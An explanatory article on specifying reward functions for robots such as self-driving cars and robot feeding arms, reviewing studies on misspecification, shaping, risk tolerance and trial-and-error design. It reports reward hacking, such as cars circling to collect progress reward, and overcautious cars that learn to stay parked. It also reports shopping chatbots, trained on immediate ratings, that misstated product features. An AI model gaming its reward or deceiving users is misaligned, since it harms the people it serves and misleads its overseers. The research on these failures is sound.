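# Specifying objectives for robots that must satisfy people over long periods

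## What a robot's objective is and whom it must satisfy

A robot's objective is the rule that scores its behaviour. Engineers write the rule, or work it out from what people say and do, and the robot's software looks for the behaviour with the highest score. For a machine that welds car doors, the rule can be short, since a sound weld is easy to define and everyone in the plant wants the same one. A machine that drives people to work or feeds them is harder to score because the people around it want different things, they may change their minds, and some effects of its behaviour reach them only after weeks or months.

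Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software improves its behaviour by trying things and collecting rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that the problem of specifying an objective also arises in motion planning and control, where engineers define a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise.

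### A car and a feeding arm

Many times a second, an autonomous car carrying a passenger across a city senses the road, other vehicles and pedestrians, and sets its steering, throttle and brakes. Knox and colleagues note that much of the trip's value comes at the end, when the passenger has or hasn't arrived. A designer therefore has little basis for scoring the minutes before that.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that feeds a person with paralysis. The arm sits on a wheelchair or a hospital table and holds a fork. The user picks a piece of food on a phone screen, and the arm skewers it, finds the user's face with a camera and brings the fork to the mouth. The user controls how close the fork stops and how fast it moves near the face. Five people with motor impairments each ate a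 meal with the arm on a university campus, as did a man with quadriplegia who had worked on the design as a colleague. He then used it at home for five days and ten meals. The arm is slow, with a median bite on campus taking between one minute and nearly two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

### Trajectories, returns and weights

At each step, the robot is in some state, such as the positions of the fork, face and plate, and takes an action that leads to a new state. A *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions, such as a journey or a bite carried from plate to mouth. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over the trajectory. Learning or planning software searches for the policy with the highest average return.

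Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The factor lies between 0 and 1 and applies again at every step. With a factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward one minute ahead keeps about 0.25% of its weight. A designer who picks the factor for convenience is therefore also deciding how far ahead the robot looks.

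Where do the rewards come from? A common answer, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, adopt, is to measure some aspects of the behaviour, called *features*, and give each a *weight* that says how much it counts. If Φ(τ) lists the feature totals for a trajectory τ and w lists the weights, then

r(τ) = w·Φ(τ) = w₁Φ₁(τ) + w₂Φ₂(τ) + …

Suppose the designer of a feeding arm measures two things each time the arm delivers a bite: Φ₁, how many seconds the delivery takes, and Φ₂, how many of those seconds the fork is moving fast near the face. Less of each is better, so both weights are negative. The numbers below are invented.

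| Transfer | Φ₁ | Φ₂ | Return with w = (−1, −4) | Return with w = (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 12 | 3 | −24 | −15 |
| Gentle | 18 | 0 | −18 | −18 |

The gentle transfer scores higher with the first pair of weights, and the brisk one scores higher with the other. Multiplying both weights by ten would not change this ranking, because only their ratio matters. At (−1, −4), a second of fast movement near the face counts as much against a transfer as four seconds of waiting. The two transfers tie when w₂ is −2.

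Researchers have built arms that make this trade-off. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021) compared motions planned for comfort alone, for efficiency alone and for both, along with a fixed pose. The pandemic kept the team from recruiting people with motor impairments, so its six volunteers had no disability, and a balance between comfort and efficiency based on them might not suit the people who need the arm. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) recruited people with paralysis for a kitchen task with a mobile robot. It studied their preferences for the robot's speed, how often it notifies them and how far away it stays, each of which could serve as a feature.

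Driving needs a longer list of criteria. Knox and colleagues name progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside, and the objective must combine them all into a single number. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the right combination also varies with region, weather and type of road.

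### The intended reward and the proxy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works on those terrains, but it doesn't give lava a sensible value, so the robot drives into lava when it encounters it. The function Alice wrote is the *proxy reward*. The function that would have captured what she wanted, including a penalty for lava, is the *intended reward*, which many papers call the true reward.

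*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) keeps the same division and assumes that the true reward is too complex for anyone to codify exactly. In both papers, the true reward expresses what the designer wants. That is too narrow for a feeding arm, because the designer is not the person being fed. For machines that serve other people, a better definition of the intended reward is the function that would rank behaviour as the people concerned would rank it on reflection. Nobody can write that function out, but defining the reward this way makes clear what counts as an error.

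*Reward misspecification* is a difference between the proxy and the intended reward that changes which behaviour scores highest. If a user's own weights are (−1, −4) and the designer writes (−1, −1), the arm serves brisk transfers to someone who wants gentle ones. If the designer writes (−1, −3) instead, the gentle transfer in the table still scores highest, so the error does no harm there. But if two fast seconds near the face could shorten a transfer by seven seconds, the robot would choose the faster transfer even though the user would prefer the slower one. Whether a proxy is good enough therefore depends on the situations the robot encounters, and testing in a few of them can miss the error, as it did with Alice's lawns.

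A reward may also omit a feature that matters to the user. During his five days at home, the man in the study by Nanavati and colleagues tried to make the arm approach his face from below his eyeline, and he adjusted its resting position until it was well clear of his computer. The two-feature reward above could give the same return to an approach through his line of sight as to one below it.

### Whose interests the objective touches

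Knox and colleagues count a self-driving car's passengers, buyers, manufacturers and regulators among its stakeholders, along with taxi and ride-sharing firms and research funders. They also include people who never chose to deal with the car, such as pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, residents and society at large. These interests can conflict. A passenger late for a train may gain from a close, quick overtake that frightens a cyclist. The weights in the reward function determine whose interest prevails, even if the designer never considered the conflict. How much each party should count can differ between manufacturers, and for the same car between regions with different driving cultures, so a designer needs either several reward functions or one that takes the context as an input. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well such a function fits its stakeholders'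 interests.

A feeding arm has to satisfy a smaller, more intimate group of people. For *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems* (2019), Bhattacharjee, Cabrera and colleagues ate with five care recipients and their five carers in an assisted-living community and surveyed fifteen experts, among them occupational therapists and speech-language pathologists. The care recipients cared about pace and bite size, and two spoke of embarrassment at having to ask for help. Carers stood and bent over to feed people, which is hard on the body, so an arm could relieve them. Yet one carer pointed out that a meal is also when they talk and laugh with the person they are feeding, and some experts feared that a robot would leave its user isolated. Several experts raised nutrition or choking as concerns. Family members and others at the table also have a stake, because spoken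 prompts that help the user may annoy them.

Carers can also decide to stop using the robot. In the home study, they prepared food and refilled the plate, and one remarked that they would have to choose dishes that the man liked and the robot could pick up. The man expected his carers to offer to feed him themselves if setup took too long, and he thought that reasonable. An objective that scores only the user's experience of each bite leaves out setup time, even though his future use of the robot depends on it.

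### Approval, choice and lasting satisfaction

The word "satisfaction" covers several different measurements in this field, and confusion between them causes much of the trouble with long-term objectives.

*Approval at the moment* is how a person rates the robot during use or just after it, which researchers measure with scales. After the campus meals, Nanavati and colleagues used standard questionnaires on mental workload and usability, and the five participants' usability scores ranged from F to A+. People rate a robot by comparing it with something else, usually without saying what, and the F came from a man whose existing way of feeding himself offers much of what the robot does.

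A *choice between behaviours* makes the comparison explicit. In *WAFFLE* (2025), diners tried several methods of timing the next bite and ranked them without knowing which was which. A method based on wearable sensors received 87% of first-place rankings when people ate alone and 67% when they ate in company. Waiting for an open mouth did worst, especially in company, where diners said it interrupted the conversation. The team attributes part of the drop to the small number of trials and the variability of conversation at the table. Even so, rankings from people eating alone are weak evidence of what people prefer when they eat together.

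*Lasting satisfaction* is a person's continued approval of a robot after weeks or months, when they have seen the consequences of using it. Measuring it requires a follow-up to check whether they still use the robot, and to ask again whether they approve of it once its effects on meals, work and carers are clear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues include attitude, enjoyment and intention to use among their indicators. These are closer to lasting satisfaction than a comfort score is, but intention to use is still only a prediction of later use.

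Records of this kind are scarce. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), a man identified as Henry ran more than 130 feeding motions at home, and the newer arm was used for five days. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) still describes repeated home use as relatively rare among robots that handle objects. According to Nanavati and colleagues, table-mounted feeding robots improved their users' well-being, yet all but two of the products they discuss have left the market, perhaps because rigid, pre-set motions dropped food and strained users' necks. Products fail for many reasons, so this commercial history is suggestive at best.

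Immediate ratings and choices can mislead a designer about lasting satisfaction, partly because a person who rates a robot today has to guess at consequences that have not happened yet, and the robot's own behaviour can sway the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish the value a person expects at the end of an interaction from the value calculated from what happens afterwards. They trained shopping chatbots on immediate feedback from simulated customers. A customer's real benefit was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. As training went on, satisfaction ratings rose while real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that televisions had a resolution they lacked.

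These were chatbots, and another language model played the customers, so the size of the effect is little evidence about robots. A feeding robot also has fewer ways to mislead people than a sales chatbot does. But it can have the same problem, because a brisk transfer of food to the mouth could please someone at the first meal and tire their neck by the fortieth.

Choices have a different weakness because they rank only the options offered. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exoskeleton with two bad gaits. The wearer struggles to compare them, and a ranking would not provide an absolute measure of comfort anyway. Someone might pick the gentle transfer over the brisk one every time and still put the arm away in a cupboard. A rating or choice also applies to one bite, meal or ride, whereas the later judgement covers hurried breakfasts,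 set-up time and everything the robot displaced. Quick measurements are still useful because they catch discomfort early and take little effort. Using them to predict the later judgement would require data that pair them with the same people's judgements months later, and few deployments have run long enough to provide it.

### Writing the objective or inferring it

A designer can write the reward function by hand, choosing features and weights as in the table above. An advantage is that anyone can then read and dispute the function, but published driving rewards show how easily experts get it wrong.

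Designers can instead infer the robot's objective from people. Baraka and colleagues sort what a person can give a robot into four types: demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and rankings. Demonstrations are intuitive, but the teacher has to be able to do the task, so most people who need an assistive robot arm cannot show it what to do by hand. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Corrections are efficient for small faults, but the person has to spot the error and express it. Evaluations are easy to give but often too vague to act on, and they vary with the teacher's attention. With rankings or paired comparisons, software fits a reward function to the answers, using an assumption about how reliably people choose, and then trains the robot's policy on that function.

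In practice the two routes mix. The feeding arm's designers chose to make its distance from the mouth and its speed near the mouth adjustable, and let the user set both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues go further and treat even a handwritten reward function as evidence about what its writer wanted. Alice tested her robot where there was no lava, so adding a lava penalty to her function would not have changed the robot's behaviour in any test. The missing penalty is therefore not evidence that she was indifferent to lava, and a robot that takes this into account can avoid lava.

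## Writing a fixed objective and checking it before use

An engineer can work out which behaviour a hand-written reward function rewards most before any robot moves. They describe a few trajectories, calculate the return for each, and see whether the ranking makes sense. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Knox and colleagues turned this idea into eight checks and applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars.

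Their survey covers 19 publications, including every paper they found on reinforcement learning for driving at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for close study and asked their authors for details missing from the papers. The sample is small, its papers date from 2017 to 2020, and some of the verdicts are matters of judgement. But the most serious findings come from arithmetic on the published formulas, so anyone can check them.

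Five of the checks expose faults: unsafe shaping, a ranking that people would reject, the wrong tolerance for risk, loopholes, and missing features. The other three look for redundant features, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem. Knox and colleagues treat failing any of these as a warning that something may be wrong.

### Unsafe reward shaping

*Reward shaping* adds rewards or penalties to encourage behaviour that the designer thinks leads to success. It appeals to designers of self-driving cars because a car that rarely reaches its destination gets little reward to learn from. They might penalise the car for straying from the centre of the lane or for changing lanes, but good drivers sometimes do both. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably.

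Any feature in an objective can sometimes discourage the right action. A penalty for fuel use, for example, discourages hard acceleration even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that people do pay for fuel, and that with correct weights the penalty for a collision would far outweigh the penalty for fuel. Trading one thing people care about against another can therefore improve a trip overall. Keeping to the lane centre has no such value of its own, so a car that stays closer to the centre at the expense of something people care about makes the trip worse.

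They found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications and arguable cases in two more. Eight of the 13 were among the ten they studied closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or guaranteed that it left the best behaviour unchanged. Shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the car can reach, so a designer who watches only the speed of learning will think it helped. One of the eight, a paper by Jaritz and colleagues on a racing game, reported this side effect. Its cars missed the best racing lines partly because they kept to the middle of the track.

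The designer can address this by writing down the true reward separately and reporting the return with and without shaping, then dropping the shaping or switching to a form that has been proven safe. In the best-known safe form, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, the designer gives every situation s a score h(s) and adds a reward of h(s′) − h(s) when the car moves from s to s′. Without discounting, these added rewards sum to h(end) − h(start) over a whole trip, because the intermediate scores cancel. If all endings have the same score, every trajectory from a given start receives the same total shaping reward, so the shaping cannot change which trajectory is best. The car still gets a hint at every step about whether it is heading the right way.

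### Comparing a crash with a parked car

People struggle to score a drive, but they can often say which of two drives is better. If a reward function reverses a ranking on which nearly everyone agrees, the designer should change it. Knox and colleagues compared two trajectories whose ranking few people would dispute. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

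The table shows four of the nine, taken from Knox and colleagues' appendix. The town-driving reward comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many later studies use.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in a simulated town | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crossing a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Turning at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
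| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the preprint prints −515.71. That figure doesn't fit the reward formula or the results the authors go on to derive, and −2,342 fits both.)

The town-driving reward gives one point for each metre of progress. If damage ranges from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues assume, wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002 points. A car that crashes after 500 metres keeps its 500 points for progress and loses about two for leaving its lane. With the safe form of shaping, it would lose the 500 points, because a crash and an arrival would have the same final score.

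These returns depend on assumptions about speed and route length, such as a route of one kilometre where a paper gave no length. One of the seven failures is the racing game, where road-safety standards don't apply, so a fairer count is six out of eight. The calculation also ignores discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted future rewards during training. It therefore tests the objective as written and is only weak evidence of how often the trained cars crashed.

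### Calculating how much risk a reward accepts

The junction and crowd rewards put the three outcomes in the right order: arriving, then staying parked, then crashing. The order alone doesn't show how much danger they tolerate. For that, consider a car that completes a trip with probability p and crashes halfway with probability 1 − p. Its average return is pG(success) + (1 − p)G(crash), where G is the return for each outcome. A car that stays parked gets G(idle) for certain. The *indifference point* is the value of p at which the two are equal:

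G(idle) = pG(success) + (1 − p)G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Driving earns more than staying parked only if the car completes a larger share of its trips than this.

Few people have a feeling for p, so Knox and colleagues convert it into distance. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, each of full length, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half the route. So

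km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + ½) × length of a trip

Suppose a designer gives +100 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of arriving is p = 50/150 = 1/3, or one successful trip for every two crashes. If crashes happen halfway through the trip on average, the car then drives (½ + ½) × 10 = 10 km per crash. A car that crashes less often than that earns more on average by driving than by staying parked, though the designer may have thought the penalty was severe.

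Designers can also run the calculation backwards, choosing the crash rate first and solving for the penalty. With G(idle) at zero, the formulas reduce to

crash penalty = G(success) × (km per crash / length of a trip − ½)

For one crash per million kilometres, the penalty is 100 × (100,000 − ½), or about 10 million, which most designers wouldn't arrive at by intuition.

Knox and colleagues compared the published rewards with estimates of police-reported collisions among American drivers. The least safe driver in their comparison is a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, whose risk they estimated by multiplying the ordinary risk at that age by 37. None of the nine rewards set a higher safety standard than that. The crowd reward was the strictest, with an indifference point of 1.02 km per crash, compared with 0.11 km for the junction reward. By their estimates, a drunk teenager drives about 2,000 times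 farther between crashes than the crowd reward's indifference point, or roughly 2,000 km. In the 10 km example, the designer would need a penalty of about 20,000 to match the drunk teenager's safety and about 750,000 to match a sober teenager's.

The comparison is rough because the junction and crowd routes are only about 20 and 40 metres long, a metre of junction is more dangerous than an average metre of road, and police reports miss minor bumps. But these differences seem unlikely to account for a 2,000-fold gap.

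The same calculation works for a robot arm that feeds people. If a delivered bite earns 1 point, leaving the food on the plate earns 0 and jabbing the person's gums loses 200, then feeding with one jab for every 200 successful bites scores the same as leaving the food on the plate. The person being fed can judge whether that rate is tolerable far more easily than they can choose a weight for the jab.

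### The objection that heavy penalties stop a car from moving

Raising the crash penalty can keep a car from learning to drive. Suppose a car partway through training still crashes on one trip in a hundred. With a penalty of 10 million, its average return per trip is about −99,900, compared with 0 for staying parked. The learning software may therefore settle on staying parked, which gives the car no experience to improve from. On this view, designers have to set a lenient crash penalty for the car to learn at all.

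Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or can openly treat the leniency as temporary shaping. The crash penalty would start small and rise to its true value as the driving improves. In the example, any penalty below 9,900 makes driving worthwhile for a car that crashes once in a hundred trips. Once it crashes only once in 10,000 trips, the designer can raise the penalty to nearly a million. They also point out that the penalty that gets a learner moving depends on its current skill. The true reward should not, because it describes the task, and a real crash does the same harm however well the learner usually drives. If the car is still not safe enough when the penalty reaches its full value, it should stay parked.

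The reasoning is convincing, but Knox and colleagues ran no experiment on it, and they list a demonstration as future work. Later results confirm that the worry is real. *DriveMind* (2025), which uses vision-language models to help write driving rewards, compared its method with several older ones. Two of them produced cars that hardly moved, but these methods gave no reward for driving, so they are poor evidence against combining a heavy penalty with a reward for arriving. A closer case combined a reward for smooth driving with large safety penalties, and it produced comfortable but often overcautious driving.

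### Loopholes and missing features

Some faults show up only after training. In the classic loophole, a car drives in circles to keep collecting the reward for progress. If a reward gives one point per metre driven and 100 for arriving, a one-kilometre trip earns 1,100 points and two kilometres of circling earn 2,000. Knox and colleagues suggest that engineers who see odd behaviour calculate the return of that trajectory, alter the trajectory just enough to remove the bad part, and calculate the return again. If the bad version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole, and the engineers should remove whatever encourages the behaviour. For the circling car, they could give points for reducing the distance left to the destination and take them back for increasing it, so that a full circle earns nothing.

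Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect the designers noticed any such loopholes during testing and removed them by tuning. The racing car that kept to the middle of the track exploited a subtle loophole.

Missing features are harder to spot because they don't appear in the formula. A reward that counts progress but not the passenger's experience does not penalize hard acceleration or sudden braking. Knox and colleagues compared the ten rewards with their own list of driving criteria, and all ten lacked at least one item. The rewards most often included time, collisions and progress. Whether a criterion counts as missing depends on how generously one reads the formula. A penalty on acceleration, for instance, covers some of a passenger's discomfort but not the fright of a car that brakes safely but late.

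The remedy is to add what is missing, but their own attempts show how difficult that can be. To measure progress, they considered the fraction of the route that the car completes. They would much rather use a taxi service that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off than one that always drops its passengers halfway, yet both average one half. Obeying the law is also hard to measure, because fines, hours in court and time in prison come in different units. To measure passenger experience, they considered a survey after each ride, but people report their feelings with some bias and might tire of the questions. They wondered whether a better measure would be whether the passenger chooses the service again. That is closer to lasting satisfaction, but the answer may come weeks after the ride being scored.

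A designer can also add too many features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that too many terms make a reward harder to tune and can give the learner conflicting incentives. It advises designers to define success first and then add only the terms they need to judge driving quality. Designers who follow this advice must still decide which omissions people will tolerate.

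Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could express every feature in the same unit by giving it a price in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure that agencies use to weigh small changes in the risk of death against costs. Suppose a 10 km ride is worth $20 and a crash kills one person and does no other damage. The indifference point is then about 580,000 successful rides per death, or one death every 5.8 million kilometres. A regulator might well find that too lenient, but stating a price at least makes clear what is in dispute.

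### Warning signs

Two features may measure the same thing. A car's reward might include a penalty for collisions and another for repair bills, so damage to the car counts twice. Knox and colleagues would split the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs, then drop the repairs part because the repair-bill penalty already covers it.

Tuning by trial and error is another warning sign. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights or features by hand until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way, like Alice's, may fail in situations that nobody tested. The recommended practice is to change the true reward only when the car's behaviour shows that the reward measures the wrong outcome, and to limit all other tuning to the shaping.

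The last warning sign is a reward function published without the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a trip, which are needed to interpret its numbers. Only one of the ten papers gave all three. It used a discount factor of 0.9 with ten steps a second, so a collision one second ahead counts for only about 35% of its stated penalty. With a factor of 0.99, it would count for about 90%. Two teams could therefore publish the same crash penalty and train cars that treat danger very differently. The remedy is to write out the full specification and the reason for each choice, which may also reveal mistakes.

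### Whether published rewards have improved

Reviews of more recent research find many of the same habits. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator. It lists 72 that penalise collisions and 38 that penalise straying from the lane centre or planned path, the most familiar kind of shaping. Only seven are listed as penalising traffic offences such as running a red light, and four as penalising jerk, the abrupt changes in acceleration that passengers notice. Eleven papers end a training run if the car stays still for too long, so cars that learn not to move are evidently still a practical problem.

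Delavari and colleagues say that reliance on sparse or poorly shaped rewards remains a pervasive limitation. They also object that researchers usually merge several objectives into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them. Ranking the objectives is an alternative. Their review mixes older and newer papers and records the terms in each reward but not their weights, so it can't show whether more rewards now rank a parked car above a crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly found that researchers often formulate the terms for safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules inadequately, and it called for a framework to validate rewards.

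The old checks are still useful for recent objectives. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards its car at each step for speed and for progress along the lane, and subtracts a penalty that grows with distance from the lane centre. At the end, it adds a reward for completing the route or subtracts a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The lane-centre term is shaping. The speed and progress terms overlap, because a faster car covers more ground in each step. A car that crashes halfway also keeps the reward it has accumulated, so it scores below a parked car only if the crash penalty exceeds that reward. The accumulated reward is larger on a longer route, so a penalty that was big enough for a short test drive may no longer be.

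The clearest improvement is in *CaRL* (2025), which replaces the usual sum of shaped terms with one main measure, the share of the route the car completes. Infractions either end the episode or multiply that share by a factor below one. When the team increased the amount of experience in each training update, a popular shaped reward stopped working well, while the simpler one held up or improved. On a demanding CARLA benchmark, the car beat other reinforcement-learning methods with more complex rewards by a large margin. Better driving scores don't show how much risk a reward allows, however. If the only penalty for a crash is that the episode ends, a car that crashes halfway keeps its credit for half the route and still outscores one that never set off.

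*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that earlier safety terms were too simple for real roads. It proposes a risk-aware objective and ways to decide which aim takes priority when aims conflict. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) uses a software agent to write shaped rewards and judges the results by how often the car completes its task. This saves labour, but a ride that frightens its passenger still counts as a success if the car arrives. These papers show that some groups are writing better rewards than in 2020, but common practice has changed much less.

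Some developers now train a model to supply part of the reward instead of writing it all by hand. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), current rewards for driving models include rules and benchmark scores, hand-weighted terms, and learned reward models for qualities that are hard to write as rules. Knox and colleagues note that nearly all their checks also apply to learned rewards, except the check on trial-and-error design. An engineer can't read a neural network's weights like a formula, but can still have the network score a crash and a parked car and compare the two scores.

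## Revising the objective by trial and error

Few engineers get a reward function right without testing it, so they propose one, train a policy on it, watch the robot's behaviour, adjust a weight or a term, and repeat until the robot does roughly what they want. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way.

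Trial and error is attractive because people find it easier to judge behaviour than formulas. But each round tests the reward together with one learning algorithm, one set of training settings and a few situations. An adjustment that improves the behaviour may have corrected the objective, or it may only suit that combination.

### An hour of reward design

Booth and colleagues studied how experts work by giving 30 of them an hour each on a deliberately simple problem. The participants came from four American research universities, and just over half were doctoral students. They had to train a simulated creature on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty, has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. The goal is to keep it from being hungry for as many of 200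 steps as possible. The first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four one.

Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward function with four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. An obvious reward function gives 1 point for every step without hunger and nothing otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it, yet 97% of the participants added shaping, such as a reward for not being thirsty. On average, they each tried about four reward functions.

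The researchers then calculated the best policy under each final reward and checked whether it avoided hunger as well as the best policy under the obvious reward. A reward whose policy did worse had failed to describe the task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed this check, but only 47% passed when the two were as far apart as possible.

For example, one participant gave 1 point for a step with neither hunger nor thirst, 0.5 for a step with only one of them, and −0.05 for a step with both. If the food is three steps from the water and thirst returns ten steps after the creature leaves the water, which is the average, the creature walks to the food (3 × 0.5), eats for seven steps (7 × 1) and walks back hungry and thirsty (3 × −0.05).

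| Distance to the food | Reward for one round trip | Reward for staying at the water equally long |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 8.35 in 13 steps | 6.5 |
| 9 steps | 5.05 in 19 steps | 9.5 |

When the food is far away, the creature earns more by staying at the water, where it is always hungry but gets half a point per step for not being thirsty. A designer who tested only the layout with food nearby would have seen a well-fed creature and stopped revising the objective.

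Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said as they worked, and traced most of the invalid rewards to the habit of judging how good each state was and giving better states higher numbers. At some point, 83% of the experts did this. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, although the learning algorithm maximises the sum. The four numbers above look sensible as a ranking of states, but they fail as rewards because the agent can repeatedly collect half a point for a state that was only supposed to be a stop on the way to the food.

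### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Even a reward that describes the task correctly can be *overfit*, meaning that it works with the algorithm and settings its designer used but does worse than another reward with different ones. To measure this, Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout. They retrained every reward these people had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms, and counted a submission as overfit if a discarded reward clearly beat it with any algorithm. Of the 22 submissions, 15 (68%) were overfit. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

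The criterion is lenient, since "clearly" meant a lead of 20,000 hunger-free steps over 5,000 training episodes, or four steps per 200-step episode, and a lead with one algorithm was enough. The researchers also ignored which algorithm each participant had chosen. The 68% therefore reflects how often a designer discarded a reward that would have served someone else better, and doesn't show that the submitted rewards were bad choices for the people who made them.

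A larger experiment without participants supports the same conclusion. The team trained creatures on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the creatures avoided hunger. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). These results all come from one toy problem with an agreed measure of success. Driving and feeding have no such measure, and their designers tune more numbers, so there is little reason to expect those designers to do better.

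### Writing one reward for each situation

Trial and error is difficult partly because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one room often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each room and the robot combines them.

Averaging the weights would not work, because many of them are arbitrary. In a room without a vase, any weight on distance from the vase gives the same behaviour. The method therefore treats each written reward as evidence about the intended one, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did with Alice's reward. Let w̃ᵢ be the weights that the designer wrote for room i, and τᵢ the best trajectory in that room under those weights. For any candidate w for the intended weights, the method assumes

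P(w̃ᵢ | w) = exp(β r(τᵢ; w)) / Zᵢ(w)

Here r(τᵢ; w) is the return of that trajectory under the candidate, and β measures how reliably the designer picks weights that produce good behaviour. Zᵢ(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the weights the designer could have written. A candidate therefore gets more credit when the chosen behaviour has a higher return under it than the behaviour other weights would have produced. In a room without a vase, candidates that differ only in the vase weight get equal credit, so the robot learns nothing about that weight. The robot multiplies these probabilities across rooms and by any prior over w, then plans with the average of the resulting distribution.

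Ratner and colleagues tested the method on 30 people with grid worlds and 60 with a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants used sliders to set weights, either for one environment at a time or for all of them at once. Across the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. It also reduced *regret*, the intended reward that the robot loses by following the designed one, by 69.8% in environments they hadn't seen. Some of that gain could have come from the statistical inference rather than from designing the rewards separately, so the team applied a similar inference to the rewards designed for all environments at once. This helped in the grid worlds, but separate design still had significantly lower regret in both studies.

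Follow-up experiments in the grid worlds found smaller reductions, of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With two or all five present, it did about as well as ordinary design. It saved time with five environments but not significantly with three, seven or nine.

These participants were online workers, and their task was easier than a real designer's because they could see the target trajectory and only had to find weights that reproduced it. The method also cannot add a feature that nobody listed. For a feeding arm, it might sensibly combine a reward designed for meals eaten alone with one designed for meals in company, but only if the designer already knew what good behaviour looked like in each setting.

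### Scoring agreement with a person's ranking

Both approaches so far require the designer to run the robot, at least in simulation, to judge a reward. The *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced, scores a reward without training anything. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by their returns. If P pairs agree, Q disagree and there are no ties, then

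coefficient = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If some pairs are tied, the denominator becomes √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), where X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward and Y is the number tied only by the person.

In one example, a car receives a reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. Setting off with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing has an average reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks this gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The four options make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

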